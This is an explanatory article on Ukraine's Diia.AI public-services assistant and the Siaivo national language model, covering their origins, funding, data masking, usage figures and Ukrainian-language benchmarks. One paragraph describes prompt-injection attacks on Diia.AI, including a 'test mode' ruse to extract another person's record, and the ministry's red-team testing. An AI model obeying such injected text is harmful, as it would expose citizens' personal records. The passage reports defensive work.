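# Diia.AI and Siaivo, Ukraine's state AI assistant and national language model

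## How the two projects began, up to the agreement of June 2025

Diia.AI and Siaivo are two linked artificial intelligence projects of the Ukrainian state. Diia.AI is a chat assistant that answers questions about public services and delivers some of them. It opened in 2025 and runs on Gemini, a model that Google offers as a service. Siaivo is a Ukrainian language model that the telecom operator Kyivstar is building at its own expense and has committed to handing over to the state. Ukrainians chose its name by public vote in March 2026, and the latest promised date for public access is January 2027. The Ministry of Digital Transformation leads the government's part in both projects.

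### Diia and the ministry

The assistant is named after Diia ("action"), the state's mobile app and web portal for documents and public services. The ministry presented Diia in Kyiv on 27 September 2019, and the first version offered 33 online services, according to Ukrinform's *Ministry of Digital Transformation*. After Russia's full-scale invasion, the ministry added a digital identity document for people who had fled without papers, an application for displaced persons' benefits, and a service for people whose homes the war had destroyed, according to the government site Digital State UA.

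Officials usually say Diia has 23 million users, which is roughly the app's audience. Apolitical, a network for public servants, reports 22.9 million users for the app and just over 6 million accounts for the portal, although the portal offers more services (over 150, against about 65). Diia.AI opened on the portal, so it did not reach the app's larger audience until May 2026. In a survey by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology, which UNDP (2026) initiated together with the ministry, 59% of Ukrainians had used a government e-service in 2025, up from 55% a year earlier.

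Mykhailo Fedorov worked on the digital side of Volodymyr Zelensky's 2019 presidential campaign and then, according to DW, took over the ministry and kept it through several reshuffles, until he became defence minister in January 2026. His stated aim was for Ukraine to rank among the world's top three countries by 2030 in both developing AI and using it across the public sector. In mid-2025 Ukraine stood 63rd, according to *Ukrainian answer ChatGPT*, an article on the Ukrainian technology news site dev.ua. The ministry later reported, in the WINWIN AI Center of Excellence's *A year of AI-driven transformation* (2026), that Ukraine had risen 13 places in a year in the Oxford Insights ranking of government AI.

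That Center is the ministry's unit for building and adopting AI. Fedorov opened it in early February 2025 with a staff of two, chief executive Danylo Tsvok and chief technology officer Dmytro Ovcharenko, whom the ministry had chosen from more than a hundred applicants. It is not a separate legal entity. At the launch, deputy minister Oleksandr Borniakov said that donors would pay most of the staff and that some developers might be based in the state enterprise that runs Diia (dev.ua, *The Ministry of Digital Affairs has launched Ukraine's first AI Center of Excellence*). The Center's plans included both later projects from the start, an AI agent for Diia and a national language model. Fedorov cautioned that nobody could say Ukraine would have a rival to OpenAI or DeepSeek "tomorrow" (Danshyna, 2025, *The Ministry of Digital Transformation has created an artificial intelligence unit*).

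### What building a national model involves

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. A component called the tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens (words, parts of words or single characters) and turns them into numbers. Using parts of words is efficient because a model can assemble many forms of a word from a small stock of pieces, as the technology site ITC.ua explained in spring 2025. During training, the program repeatedly predicts the next token, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the numbers inside its network, called parameters or weights, after the predictions. A model's size is its number of parameters, usually in billions.

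Training a model from scratch is very expensive, so national projects tend to start from a base model that someone else has trained. The base has to be open-weight, meaning that its developer publishes the parameters under a licence that lets others download them, run them on their own computers and alter them. (Ukrainian officials generally call this "open source".) Continued pre-training then repeats the guessing exercise on new text, in this case Ukrainian. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example requests paired with good answers, so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing the text. An AI agent also needs a layer that connects the model to other software so that it can act on requests. For example, when a user asks for an income certificate, the agent in Diia fills in the data and sends the document.

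Ovcharenko described this route in April 2025 to DOU, a site for Ukrainian programmers. He said the team would not train a model from scratch or use a Chinese one, according to a summary of his remarks in dev.ua's *We are not considering Chinese models and approaches*. He named Meta's Llama, Mistral and Google's Gemma as the usual bases for national models (the partners later settled on Gemma) and was considering two sizes, 1 to 5 billion parameters and 12 to 16 billion. The available training text included news, Wikipedia and open collections, of which Malyuk, with 113 gigabytes of cleaned text, was one of the largest. Development had not begun, and the team was still defining the model's tasks, estimating a budget and looking for a funder.

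### The officials' case

Fedorov announced the national model at a Forbes conference on AI on 28 March 2025. According to Espreso's *Ukraine announces development of its first Ukrainian-language AI model* (2025), he was already presenting it as a matter of national security. Over the following months he and his colleagues made four main claims for it.

One argument for a national model concerned language. In a column that expert.in.ua summarised, Fedorov wrote that foreign models such as ChatGPT and Claude support Ukrainian only to a limited degree and miss historical and political context. The ministry told ITC.ua much the same, adding dialects and terminology to the list of weaknesses, but gave no test scores. Mykhailo Nestor, who runs digital product development at Kyivstar, was more specific in dev.ua's *A large language model from the Ministry of Digital Affairs and Kyivstar*. He said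 that a model built mainly for English invents words and drops terms when asked to adapt legal texts to Ukrainian law. Supporters disagreed on this point. Maksym Korzhenevskyi, founder of the firm MK-Consulting, backed the project but acknowledged that many models already handled Ukrainian very well.

Korzhenevskyi worried that developers train models on open text from the internet, some of it from Russian state media. He gave examples in dev.ua's *It's better to do something than nothing*. A model asked about the Malaysian airliner MH17, which was shot down over eastern Ukraine in 2014, would reply that the flight "crashed". Asked about the UPA, Ukraine's wartime insurgent army, it would describe an organisation bent on ethnic purity. Crimea became the standard test. Fedorov's interview of 24 June 2025 appears in the WINWIN AI Center of Excellence's *Siaivo* under the headline "Ukraine's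 LLM will definitely know whose Crimea it is". The ministry told ITC.ua that the model would hold "a pro-Ukrainian view of the world".

Borniakov went further and said that Ukraine needed an AI that draws on libraries, state archives and public institutions, and not on the open internet at all, as NV (2025) reported. The chosen method, continued pre-training, cannot produce such a model, because it starts with a base model that has already learned from the open internet and shifts what that model has learned without deleting it. Kyivstar's parent company likewise announced a model "trained exclusively on Ukrainian data sources", which can be true only of the additional training.

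The ministry's remaining claims were about data and money. When an official or a soldier uses a foreign service, the text of the request leaves the country, and the ministry told ITC.ua that this was the main obstacle to using AI in defence systems. Fedorov argued in *Why Does Ukraine Need Its Own LLM?* that with its own model, Ukraine could keep everything on its own infrastructure and also use its unusually rich battlefield data. Providers charge by the token, and tokenizers designed around English split Ukrainian text into more tokens. Korzhenevskyi estimated that the same sentence costs two or even three times as much to process in Ukrainian than in English. A tokenizer made for Ukrainian would narrow the gap, and the saving could be large for a state that handles so many requests. Diia's support team alone was receiving about 100,000 a month.

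### Whether Ukraine needed a separate model

Data security is a weaker argument for a national model than it looks, because Ukraine can keep its data at home by running any open-weight model on Ukrainian servers. The ministry's Center was already testing models locally in spring 2025. Running a model locally also answers the fear that a foreign supplier could cut off access, for which Tim Roman, a designer who supported the project, cited Elon Musk and Starlink. Only the claims about language, Russian narratives and the price of tokens are reasons for new training, and how much is needed depends on how badly existing models perform.

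Several specialists doubted the plan. Andriy Nikonenko, a machine learning manager at the software company Turnitin, told ITC.ua that there was "objectively not enough" Ukrainian text to train a large model fully, and that leading American companies used more than 25,000 Nvidia processors for theirs. He recommended adapting ready-made models and noted that someone would have to maintain and update a model for years. Konstantin Korsun, a former head of Ukraine's computer emergency response team, called a national model utopian in dev.ua's *AI Center of Excellence*, saying that the money did not exist and that such investment made sense only for products with a global market.

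The ministry's choice of continued pre-training addressed much of this criticism, because it meant adapting an existing model. But it invited the opposite complaint. Maksym Merkulov, co-founder of the company ReadEd, expected only a fine-tuned GPT on the state's own server, and thought the government should keep to its core functions.

A Ukrainian model made this way already existed. INSAIT, the Bulgarian institute behind the national model BgGPT, had released MamayLM, which according to dev.ua beat much larger models, including Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, on questions from Ukraine's university entrance examination. This was good evidence that a modest team could improve a model's Ukrainian with further training, but it also meant the ministry had to explain what a second such model would add. The best answer in 2025 was control over the training text, the tokenizer and later versions,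 along with material from archives and institutions that no foreign team could obtain. Nestor gave a commercial argument. He said that only people who had never launched a heavily used product could propose taking a ready-made model, and that the experience would remain useful because a team that had done the work once could move to a newer base model far more cheaply.

### The memorandum of June 2025

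Fedorov and Kyivstar's chief executive, Oleksandr Komarov, signed a memorandum of cooperation in Kyiv on 17 June 2025. Kyivstar agreed to build the model. According to Fedorov's article, the company was to set up a project office, recruit the team, provide computing power for preliminary training and finance the entire development, with nothing from the state budget. A year later, Ekonomichna Pravda's *"Сяйво" не зійшло за графіком* summarised the ministry's duties as coordinating the experts, preparing training data and setting the ethical rules. Three bodies were to oversee the work: a coordination committee for strategy, a technical board for architecture and training, and an ethics board for the use of data.

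The ministry had been publicly looking for business partners since the spring, and Kyivstar "proactively volunteered to help", Borniakov said in dev.ua's *This is a large enough resource for which we have no opportunity*. Nestor said that the idea was the ministry's, that Kyivstar had been thinking along the same lines and got in touch, and that no one had barred other companies from doing the same. "We are not contractors," he added. Neither side mentioned a tender, and the state was buying nothing that it could put out to bid. The state did have something to buy for its AI Factory, a separate computing infrastructure project, and dev.ua's *Head of EPAM Ukraine* mentions that the notice appeared on Prozorro, the public procurement system.

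Cost estimates varied. In April, Ovcharenko had estimated $1.5 to 8 million, based on other countries' experience. dev.ua's *Kyivstar will create a Ukrainian national large-scale language model* reports that at the signing the partners said only "millions of dollars" and Nestor put the technical team at 10 to 15 people. By July, Kyivstar was estimating an initial cost of $1.5 to 2 million and a peak need for 64 high-end Nvidia processors, but did not say where it would get them. In August, Borniakov estimated $1 to 3 million. For comparison, dev.ua cited $100 million for Bulgaria's model, BgGPT, and attributed Ukraine's lower cost to continued pre-training. But the same article notes that BgGPT was also built on an existing model, Gemma 2, so the method cannot explain the whole gap.

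NV reported, citing Borniakov, that after testing the government would receive "full rights" to the model and the partners would release it as open source. State bodies and educational institutions would use it free of charge. Borniakov said Kyivstar would decide the terms for businesses, which seems inconsistent with letting anyone download the model. But Kyivstar told dev.ua that it would build commercial products on the model and sell access to them, either through its own cloud or as installations on clients' servers. This suggests that businesses could download the model itself for free and pay for hosting and adaptation.

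This is a large part of what Kyivstar gains. It serves over 24 million mobile subscribers, and Nestor hoped to sell the support chatbots it was developing for them to banks, online shops and medical companies. Komarov spoke of the company making a "qualitative leap" in AI. Kyivstar's parent, VEON, is a Nasdaq-listed group with operators in six countries. It had already launched a Kazakh model, KazLLM, with local partners in December 2024 and was working on an Urdu model in Pakistan. VEON's *Kyivstar and Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine sign Cooperation Memorandum* (2025) links the Ukrainian model to a pledge to invest $1 billion in the country's digital infrastructure between 2023 and 2027. Kyivstar listed on Nasdaq two months after the signing. VEON's *Kyivstar Signs MoU with Ukraine’s Ministry of Economy to Accelerate AI Infrastructure* (2026) announced another memorandum a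 year later, this time with the Ministry of Economy. The sovereign model therefore depends on a foreign-owned company with a commercial interest in the AI business that follows from it.

The partners did not announce prices for business users or a cap on Kyivstar's spending. They also did not specify whether "full rights" cover the training data and code as well as the weights, who pays for maintenance after the handover, or what happens if Kyivstar stops or runs late.

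The partners promised a first version by December 2025. At the signing, Fedorov also spoke of about nine months of development, to be followed, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Kyivstar, Ministry of Digital Transformation sign memo of cooperation to create LLM* (2025), by a year of beta testing. Nine months from 17 June would end in mid-March 2026, three months after the promised date. In his April interview, Ovcharenko had arrived at December by counting nine months from the spring, "under ideal conditions", and the date stayed the same although the project found its builder only in June.

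## Diia.AI from web chat to mobile app, 2025 to 2026

The ministry offered the public an assistant before it had a Ukrainian model. In May 2025, a month before the memorandum with Kyivstar, Fedorov promised a test version on the Diia portal in June, according to the ministry. He argued that people had grown used to ChatGPT and Gemini and were now unsure how to use anything that looked different.

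The assistant opened on 1 September 2025. According to the President of Ukraine's *The Ministry of Digital Transformation Team Presented New Digital Service Projects* (2025), Fedorov showed it to Zelensky that day and said that people could already order the first service, an income certificate. This open beta, which anyone could use while testing continued, worked only on the web portal. The assistant became available in the mobile app on 14 May 2026, still as a beta, according to the ministry's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026).

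Diia.AI added voice on 15 July 2026, using technology from the speech company ElevenLabs. The ministry's *Just say your request* (2026) announced it only for the portal. On the same day, deputy minister Valeriia Koval wrote in a column for 24 Kanal that people could already ask the phone app aloud to check their traffic fines or share a car's registration document. The app seems not to have had voice yet, since EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026) reported on 18 November that the ministry was aiming to add it by the end of the year.

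### What it does and what it only explains

The assistant mostly gives advice. In March 2026 it could guide people through more than 150 services on the portal, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* (2026). The ministry had earlier put the number at over 200 in *Uniting with Global Tech Leaders for AI Development* (2025), which may include programmes outside the portal's own list. In *Diia.AI*, Fedorov gave the example of someone whose home has been damaged. The assistant suggests the eRestoration scheme and explains how to submit photographs and apply to the commission, but the owner still has to send the application.

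By July 2026 the assistant could complete far fewer services in the chat. On the portal it issued one document, the income certificate. In the app it issued residence certificates for adults and for children. The ministry counts traffic fines as a third service in the app, although the assistant only notifies the driver and supplies a payment link. The portal version can also look up information in state registers, such as a sole trader's details or a person's insurance record.

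Progress was slower than the first plan implied. In the ministry's *Our goal is to launch AI in the Diia app* (2025), Ovcharenko said in autumn 2025 that 20 services accounted for 70% of requests in Diia and that the team would start with the ten most popular. In June 2026, RBC-Ukraine asked Koval when the portal would issue anything besides the income certificate, and she answered that the next big improvement would be voice.

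### One request from start to finish

A user who needs proof of income first logs in to Diia, then types "I need an income certificate" into the chat. Diia identifies people through BankID, which has a bank confirm its customer's identity, or through their biometric documents. Koval told WIRED Greece in September 2026 that these methods cover 97% of adults.

Diia's software checks a user's message before the model answers. A filter, which the ministry calls a guardrail, blocks suspicious or harmful text. A gateway replaces identifying details with neutral placeholders, so a name might become "person 1". The masked text then goes to Gemini, which runs on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for organisations. Gemini uses the wording and context to work out which service the user wants.

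If she had asked a question instead of ordering a document, the system would also have needed reliable material for the answer. In the conference talk *Houston, We Have a Hallucination*, Ovcharenko described using retrieval-augmented generation for this. The software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question, so the model does not have to rely on what it learned in training. This reduces but does not eliminate hallucinations, which are false statements the model invents.

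Diia's own systems produce the certificate. They send a one-time request to the state register that holds the data, fill in the document, place it in her account on the portal and notify her by email. Fedorov wrote that the cloud model has no access to register data. If so, ordinary software must fill in the certificate, rather than Gemini. Gemini might misidentify the document she wants, but it is unlikely to generate a false salary figure. A wrong figure would more probably come from the register, and Ovcharenko's talk lists connecting to old and complex registers among the project's main difficulties.

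It is less clear how look-ups handle personal data. An answer about someone's tax group has to include the group, so either Diia inserts it after the model has written the sentence, or the model receives it without the person's name. Either method would be consistent with the ministry's statement that the model works only with anonymised information.

### What reaches Google

The ministry has made several claims about how it protects personal data, some stronger than others. The weakest, in the announcement of the app, is that personal data "does not enter the public Gemini model". Diia.AI uses Vertex AI, not the public Gemini chatbot, so this would be true even if the ministry sent users' names to Google. The same announcement also says that personal data stays within Diia's secure perimeter, and Digital State UA says that none of it is exposed to the model.

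These stronger claims depend on the masking. The ministry's *A global case study from Google* (2026) describes the gateway as a barrier that keeps raw personal data from the AI. Apolitical's case study, which was written with AI assistance, is the most detailed. It says that placeholders replace the identifying information, the model processes the request, and a secure government layer matches the answer to the right person. Borniakov, by then acting minister, said in dev.ua's *People just sat there and attacked us* that intermediary software "encrypts" personal data and decodes the reply. A language model can do little with encrypted text, so he was probably describing the same placeholders. All three accounts imply that the request still goes to Google's cloud, without the details the gateway recognises.

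The data is pseudonymised rather than anonymised, because Diia can put the names back. A message can also identify its writer without a name. For example, someone asking about benefits might mention a small village, a rare illness and a husband killed at the front. Masking such details reliably is difficult in any language, and none of the three accounts reports how often the gateway misses something.

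The ministry's *Ukrainian cyber resilience in focus* (2026) states that the model processes requests but does not store user data. But according to the July announcement, users can return to their full text history, so Diia does keep conversations. Koval told WIRED Greece that Diia neither collects nor stores citizens' personal data on its servers. That may be true of data from the registers, but it is hard to reconcile with saved chats in which people can type anything about themselves.

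The voice feature involves another company, ElevenLabs. Software has to turn speech into text before it can mask a name, so whichever system recognises the speech receives the unmasked recording. In its announcement, the ministry says that users must turn voice on in the settings, but it doesn't say where the recordings go or whether ElevenLabs receives them.

Public criticism has mostly concerned Diia as a whole. Global Voices' *Security concerns and legal ambiguities threaten the future* (2021) raised doubts about the app's security and legal footing a year after its release. Specialists later disagreed about whether a leaked database of Ukrainian citizens came from Diia or was compiled from older leaks, according to dev.ua's *Experts are wondering why the database, which was supposedly merged with Diia*. Neither case involved the assistant. According to dev.ua, European partners and security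 experts feared mainly, before the assistant's launch, that a language model would permanently retain personal data. The masking addresses that fear, but outsiders have only the ministry's account of how well it works.

### Dependence on Gemini

At launch the assistant ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast Google model. By May 2026 the ministry was naming only "Gemini", without a version, so the assistant may have moved to a newer one. The ministry built the assistant with its in-house technology company, also called Diia, and with Google and the Ukrainian firm KitSoft. British and Swiss aid programmes supported the work.

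Fedorov wrote that the team had also fine-tuned Gemini on material from Diia and related services. This would make changing suppliers somewhat harder, because the fine-tuning would have to be repeated on the new model, although documents used for retrieval could be moved unchanged. The gateway, the register connections and the documents, which are on the Ukrainian side, are probably most of the work. But Gemini runs only as Google's service, so Google sets the price and decides how long each version remains available.

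The ministry's AI Center has said that relying on a model run outside government raises long-term questions about cost, capacity and sovereignty, according to Apolitical, which cites a European Commission profile. Roman Kyslyi, who became the ministry's chief AI officer in 2026, told 24 Kanal in June that sovereign AI means that data must stay in Ukraine, "personal data, any other data". Diia.AI does not meet that definition, because the requests it sends to Gemini are data even when masked. Siaivo could in principle replace Gemini, but it was still in development in November 2026.

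### Errors, attacks and rules

People began trying to break the assistant as soon as it launched. "People just sat and attacked us," Borniakov said, and the team had to add another layer of protection. Such attacks are usually prompt injections, messages written to make a model ignore its instructions. For example, an attacker might tell the assistant that it is in test mode and should reveal another person's record. The best defence is to deny the model access to such records, which the ministry says it has done. Filters matter more for stopping the assistant from giving offensive or absurd answers in the state's name.

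The ministry had prepared for this with a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. The team tried every type of attack it knew, and the project put about four times as much effort into testing as into development, according to dev.ua's *Social engineering is more dangerous than DDoS* (2025). The test set contained 50,000 to 60,000 messages. Ovcharenko said that very few people had experience testing assistants in Ukrainian, and that surzhyk, the everyday mixture of Ukrainian and Russian, made the work harder. The ministry now uses the same method for its other AI products.

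Much less is public about ordinary mistakes. Ovcharenko acknowledges hallucinations in the talk, but its published summary gives no rate. Apolitical reports user satisfaction above 80% in the initial rollout, which is encouraging but a poor measure of accuracy, because someone who receives a clear but wrong answer about a benefit may still be satisfied. Fedorov noted that the assistant can answer identical questions differently and presented this as flexibility, but it is a drawback in a state service because people with the same entitlement should be told the same rules. Users can rate each answer and explain what was wrong, and the team uses these reports to improve the system.

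The public record contains little about Diia.AI's legal basis. In April 2026 the ministry published advisory guidelines on AI assistants and agents for public bodies and companies, with chapters on data protection law, risk assessment, human oversight and the protection of minors. According to the news site Daily News, the government formally permitted AI in June on the platform that staff use in Diia Centres, which provide services in person. The ministry's main announcements of Diia.AI, in September and October 2025 and May 2026, cite no comparable decision. General data protection law still applies, but the announcements do not specify who is responsible when a person loses money by following the assistant's advice.

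### How many people use it

Officials have published separate figures for the portal and the app. Borniakov gave the last of the portal totals at the ministry's summit in mid-May 2026, according to Glavnoe.in.ua's *Ukraine launches Diia.AI, the world's first national AI agent for public services* (2026).

| Period | Version | People | Messages or documents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two weeks | Portal | 20,000 | 64,000 messages | Ministry |
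| To late September 2025 | Portal | Over 35,000 | Over 1,000 certificates | Digital State UA |
| To March 2026 | Portal | Over 200,000 | Over 6,000 certificates | RBC-Ukraine |
| To mid-May 2026 | Portal | Over 350,000 | About 2 million messages | Glavnoe.in.ua |
| First 24 hours in the app | App | 100,000 | | RBC-Ukraine |
| First two weeks in the app | App | Nearly 2 million | | RBC-Ukraine |
| First month in the app | App | 3 million | | EconoTimes |

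On the portal, only about three certificates were issued per hundred users, both in September 2025 and in March 2026. Most people evidently came to ask something or try the assistant out. By May, users had sent an average of about six messages each, up from about three in the first two weeks. The total works out to roughly 235,000 messages a month, well above the 150,000 requests that Ovcharenko had planned for.

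Borniakov gave different numbers to an audience of programmers the day after the app launched. According to dev.ua, he said that the portal version had issued more than 350,000 certificates and received over 6 million requests, many of them attacks. The certificate figure is almost certainly a slip, because it matches the number of users and the ministry had counted only about 6,000 certificates two months earlier. The request figure is three times the official total, possibly because it includes messages that the filters blocked, but he did not explain it.

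The assistant gained more than eight times as many users in a month on the app as it had in over eight months on the portal, mainly because the app had a far larger audience. It reached about 6% of the portal's 6 million users and 13% of the app's nearly 23 million, so it was roughly twice as popular on the app relative to audience size. The app also showed an icon for the assistant to people who already had the app on their phones, and it sends notices of fines to the chat without users having to ask.

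EconoTimes writes that the 3 million people used the agent "to generate records and pay fines". But Koval's earlier figures for the app counted everyone who had used the assistant for any purpose, and the later total probably does the same. If people in the app order documents as rarely as people on the portal did, 3 million users would have ordered around 90,000 documents. Apolitical's projected saving of more than a million hours a year would require those users to save an average of more than 20 minutes each, including those who ordered no documents.

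### The "world's first" claim

The ministry calls Diia.AI the world's first national AI agent. The formal basis for this claim is an entry in the World Record Book, registered in Kyiv on 4 November 2025 during the WINWIN summit. Digital State UA says the entry confirms that Diia.AI was the first AI assistant to provide public services at the national level. The assistant also won an award for services to citizens at the European Commission's SEMIC conference that month, but the award was for quality and is not evidence that Diia.AI was first.

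Comparing Ukraine with other countries in РБК-Україна's *Епоха AI-агентів* (2026), Kyslyi wrote that about 80% of Singapore's 150,000 civil servants use a system called Pair Chat, and that Britain's Consult has saved officials thousands of hours and more than £500,000. Both tools are for government staff. Citizens cannot order a certificate from either, so they do not compete with Diia.AI for the same title.

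Assistants for the public are a fairer comparison. Estonia began developing Bürokratt, a network of chatbots on government websites, several years before Diia.AI, and Britain had already tested GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions from official guidance. Ukraine was therefore not the first state to offer its citizens an AI assistant. It can plausibly claim to be the first where people nationwide can ask a language model for an official document in ordinary words and receive it from the state in the same chat. Neither Pair Chat nor Consult contradicts this narrower claim, although at launch Diia.AI could issue only one type of certificate.

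Diia.AI currently does less than the agents Fedorov described, which build their own plans and carry out every stage of a task. It matches a request to one of a few prepared services and starts that service. It is an agent in the basic sense, because it acts as well as answers, but the people who designed the service still do most of the planning.

### The agentic state

The ministry's larger goal is what it calls the agentic state, in which AI agents handle a person's dealings with government and offer services before the person asks. Officials usually illustrate it with the birth of a child. In the version Tsvok gave RBC-Ukraine in March 2026, a parent writes "I've had a baby" and the agent suggests the paperwork and a package of baby supplies. In the version Koval gave three months later, the system detects that the birth has been registered, works out which benefits the family can receive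 and offers them without the parent having to write anything.

The first version needs only a good assistant, but the second needs a system that monitors the registers, which changes how Diia handles data. Koval's main privacy assurance is that Diia queries a register when a person opens a document or requests a service. A proactive service has to check people's data before they have requested anything. There is a good case for this, because many people miss benefits they do not know exist, and those who find government hardest to deal with stand to gain most. But it also means that the state decides which facts about a person trigger an offer, and a mistake could affect everyone in a category at once.

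The app already notifies drivers of traffic fines without being asked. In an interview reported by Ekonomichna Pravda, Oksana Ferchuk, who was minister by August 2026, promised that Diia would also suggest programmes and payments for which a person qualifies. It would use basic facts from the registers, such as whether the person is a student or belongs to a group with special benefits. Her team was still looking for a format that would not annoy people with notifications. She expected the first such service by the end of 2026.

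## Choosing Google's Gemma and gathering Ukrainian text

On 1 December 2025 the ministry and Kyivstar announced that they would build the national model on Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google. They had promised a first version by the end of that same month. (Reports of a move to the newer Gemma 4 followed in 2026.)

Borniakov had already ruled out the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, as well as proprietary systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. In Reuters' *Ukraine developing independent AI system with Google open technology, ministry says* (2025), he said the state was avoiding proprietary systems because the military intended to put AI into the software it uses to coordinate troops and monitor the enemy. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Meta's Llama and France's Mistral were among the options. Kyivstar described an "extensive evaluation", which used technical,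 linguistic and economic criteria according to Intelligent CIO Europe, but the partners published no scores for the models they rejected. Another reason Kyivstar gave for choosing Google was that it would strengthen economic ties with the United States, where Kyivstar had just listed its shares.

### Why Gemma

Tsvok named two criteria: how well the model already handled Ukrainian and how controllable it was during further training. Odessa Journal's *A Ukrainian LLM will be trained using Google's Gemma model* gives the ministry's full list of reasons. Gemma 3 supports over 140 languages and reads images as well as text. Its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, is 128,000 tokens. It performs well for the computing power it needs, and other teams had already used it for Ukrainian. It also comes in versions of 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, which suited the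 ministry's early plan. In spring 2025 the ministry had told ITC.ua that it would start with a pilot model, then build a medium-scale one and finally a flagship.

Other open-weight models of the time also had long context windows and could read images, so the case for Gemma depends mostly on how well it handles Ukrainian. The best public evidence came a year after the decision. In *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026) compiled 1,444 pairs of sentences that differ in one word or construction. Only one sentence in each pair is correct by the official standard. A model gets a point when it gives that sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Gemma 3 scored 80% at 12 billion parameters and 77% at 4 billion, compared with 74% for Llama 3.1 at 8 billion and 65% for Qwen 2.5 at 7 billion. The comparison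 is rough, because the researchers had to load some models at lower numerical precision than others, and they did not test Mistral. But the results suggest Gemma was a sensible choice among small models.

Larger models also made many errors in Ukrainian. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) tested seven models on 347 expert-written questions about Ukrainian grammar and spelling. Llama 4 Maverick did best, with 57% correct, and Mistral Large 3 got 51%. The test didn't include Gemma or the newest commercial models.

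The team needed a strong base model because it could add only a small amount of Ukrainian text compared with the model's original training data. Yurii Paniv, who led an earlier Ukrainian adaptation of Gemma, said in dev.ua's *One and a half times faster than Gemma 3* that Google had trained the original on about 6 trillion tokens and his team had added 35 billion, less than 1% of that. A model trained from scratch on only 35 billion tokens would contain much less knowledge of every subject, including those written about mostly in other languages, such as programming and medicine.

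### The two models that came first

The Bulgarian institute INSAIT released its first MamayLM, a 9-billion-parameter model built on an older version of Gemma, in April 2025. Version 1.0, released later that year, was built on Gemma 3 and came in sizes of 4 and 12 billion parameters. INSAIT said it coordinated that release with the Ukrainian ministry as part of the national model initiative, so MamayLM was partly a forerunner of Siaivo as well as a competitor.

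INSAIT's *MamayLM v1.0* describes how the team trained Gemma on 81 billion tokens of Ukrainian and English, mostly web pages, news and Wikipedia. They included English to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new ones. The team then trained separate versions for Ukrainian and English instructions and merged their parameters. Like its predecessor, the 12-billion-parameter version beat much larger models, including the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, on examination questions. INSAIT also reported wins over larger models in open conversation, but it used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge them, and an AI judge's preferences are weaker evidence than examination answers.

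INSAIT released MamayLM 2.0 in June 2026 in two sizes, with 12 and 27 billion parameters, both again based on Gemma 3. It opened a free public chat, offered Ukrainian institutions direct access on request and reported more than 54,000 downloads of the previous version. dev.ua's *The developers of MamayLM, an AI model for the Ukrainian language* reports that a journalist who tried the chat found that it dropped letters and whole words. The developers blamed the interface and fixed it.

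About 15 volunteers, mainly from the Ukrainian Catholic University, Lviv Polytechnic, Kyiv Polytechnic and AGH University in Kraków, built Lapa LLM in their free time by adapting the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The French startup Comand.AI, which wanted a Ukrainian model that could run on closed networks for military clients, lent them computing power. The team published the model, its code and about 25 datasets, and the ministry ran its own tests and sent comments. Paniv openly acknowledged the model's errors. His interviewer had seen Lapa credit the poet Taras Shevchenko with horror tales he never wrote, and for a while the model could not reliably give its own name.

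dev.ua reported that by December 2025 Lapa, MamayLM and Gemma had the three highest average scores on a public ranking of open models for Ukrainian. On the grammar test, Babarytskyi and colleagues compared each adapted model with the Gemma version it started from, so their results show more precisely what the extra training changed.

| Type of sentence | Gemma 3 12B | Lapa 12B | Gemma 3 4B | MamayLM 4B |
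|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and verb agreement | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forms copied from Russian | 85% | 95% | 77% | 94% |
| Case required by a verb | 78% | 78% | 83% | 73% |
| Form of address (vocative) | 27% | 56% | 25% | 51% |
| All pairs | 80% | 89% | 77% | 87% |

Ukrainian speakers change the ending of a name when they address the person directly, so Oleh becomes "Olezhe". The unadapted models usually rated the wrong form as more likely. Further training roughly doubled their scores, but only to about the level of guessing. The right form often takes more tokens, and when the researchers corrected for sentence length, Lapa reached 95%. Training did not improve the models' choice of case after a verb. MamayLM's score fell, but the test had only 60 pairs, so the drop could be chance.

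Training also did little to correct mistakes that Ukrainians often make in writing. The adapted models still preferred a common but non-standard phrase for "raise a question" three times out of four. A model learns whatever its training text contains, including errors, and both teams trained largely on web text. This is a good reason for Siaivo's developers to seek out edited books and textbooks. The researchers also note that a simple word list could catch most of the remaining errors.

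### Fewer tokens for the same text

Lapa's main technical change was to the tokenizer. Models differ a lot in how many tokens they use for the same Ukrainian text. *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026) calculates that a 1,000-word court decision takes about 2,434 tokens with Llama 4 and 3,902 with Qwen 3, which is 60% more.

Gemma has a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens shared among all its languages. The Lapa team replaced about 80,000 of them with Ukrainian ones, so that more Ukrainian words fit into one or two tokens. The same Ukrainian text needs 1.5 times fewer tokens as a result, according to Lapa LLM's *lapa-v0.1.3-instruct*.

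If a paragraph of a benefits guide takes 150 tokens with Gemma's tokenizer and 100 with Lapa's, processing a million such paragraphs at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens would cost $150 with Gemma's and $100 with Lapa's. A model writes one token at a time, so it would also need 100 steps instead of 150 to produce the paragraph. The context window would hold about 1,280 such paragraphs instead of 853. A state that runs the model on its own servers pays for machines and electricity instead of tokens, but the saving is similar because each machine can handle more requests. Lapa's team claims three times less computation, which overstates the saving. Most of the computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so it would fall by a third. The part that compares every token with every other grows with the square of that number, but even that part would shrink by a factor of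 only 2.25.

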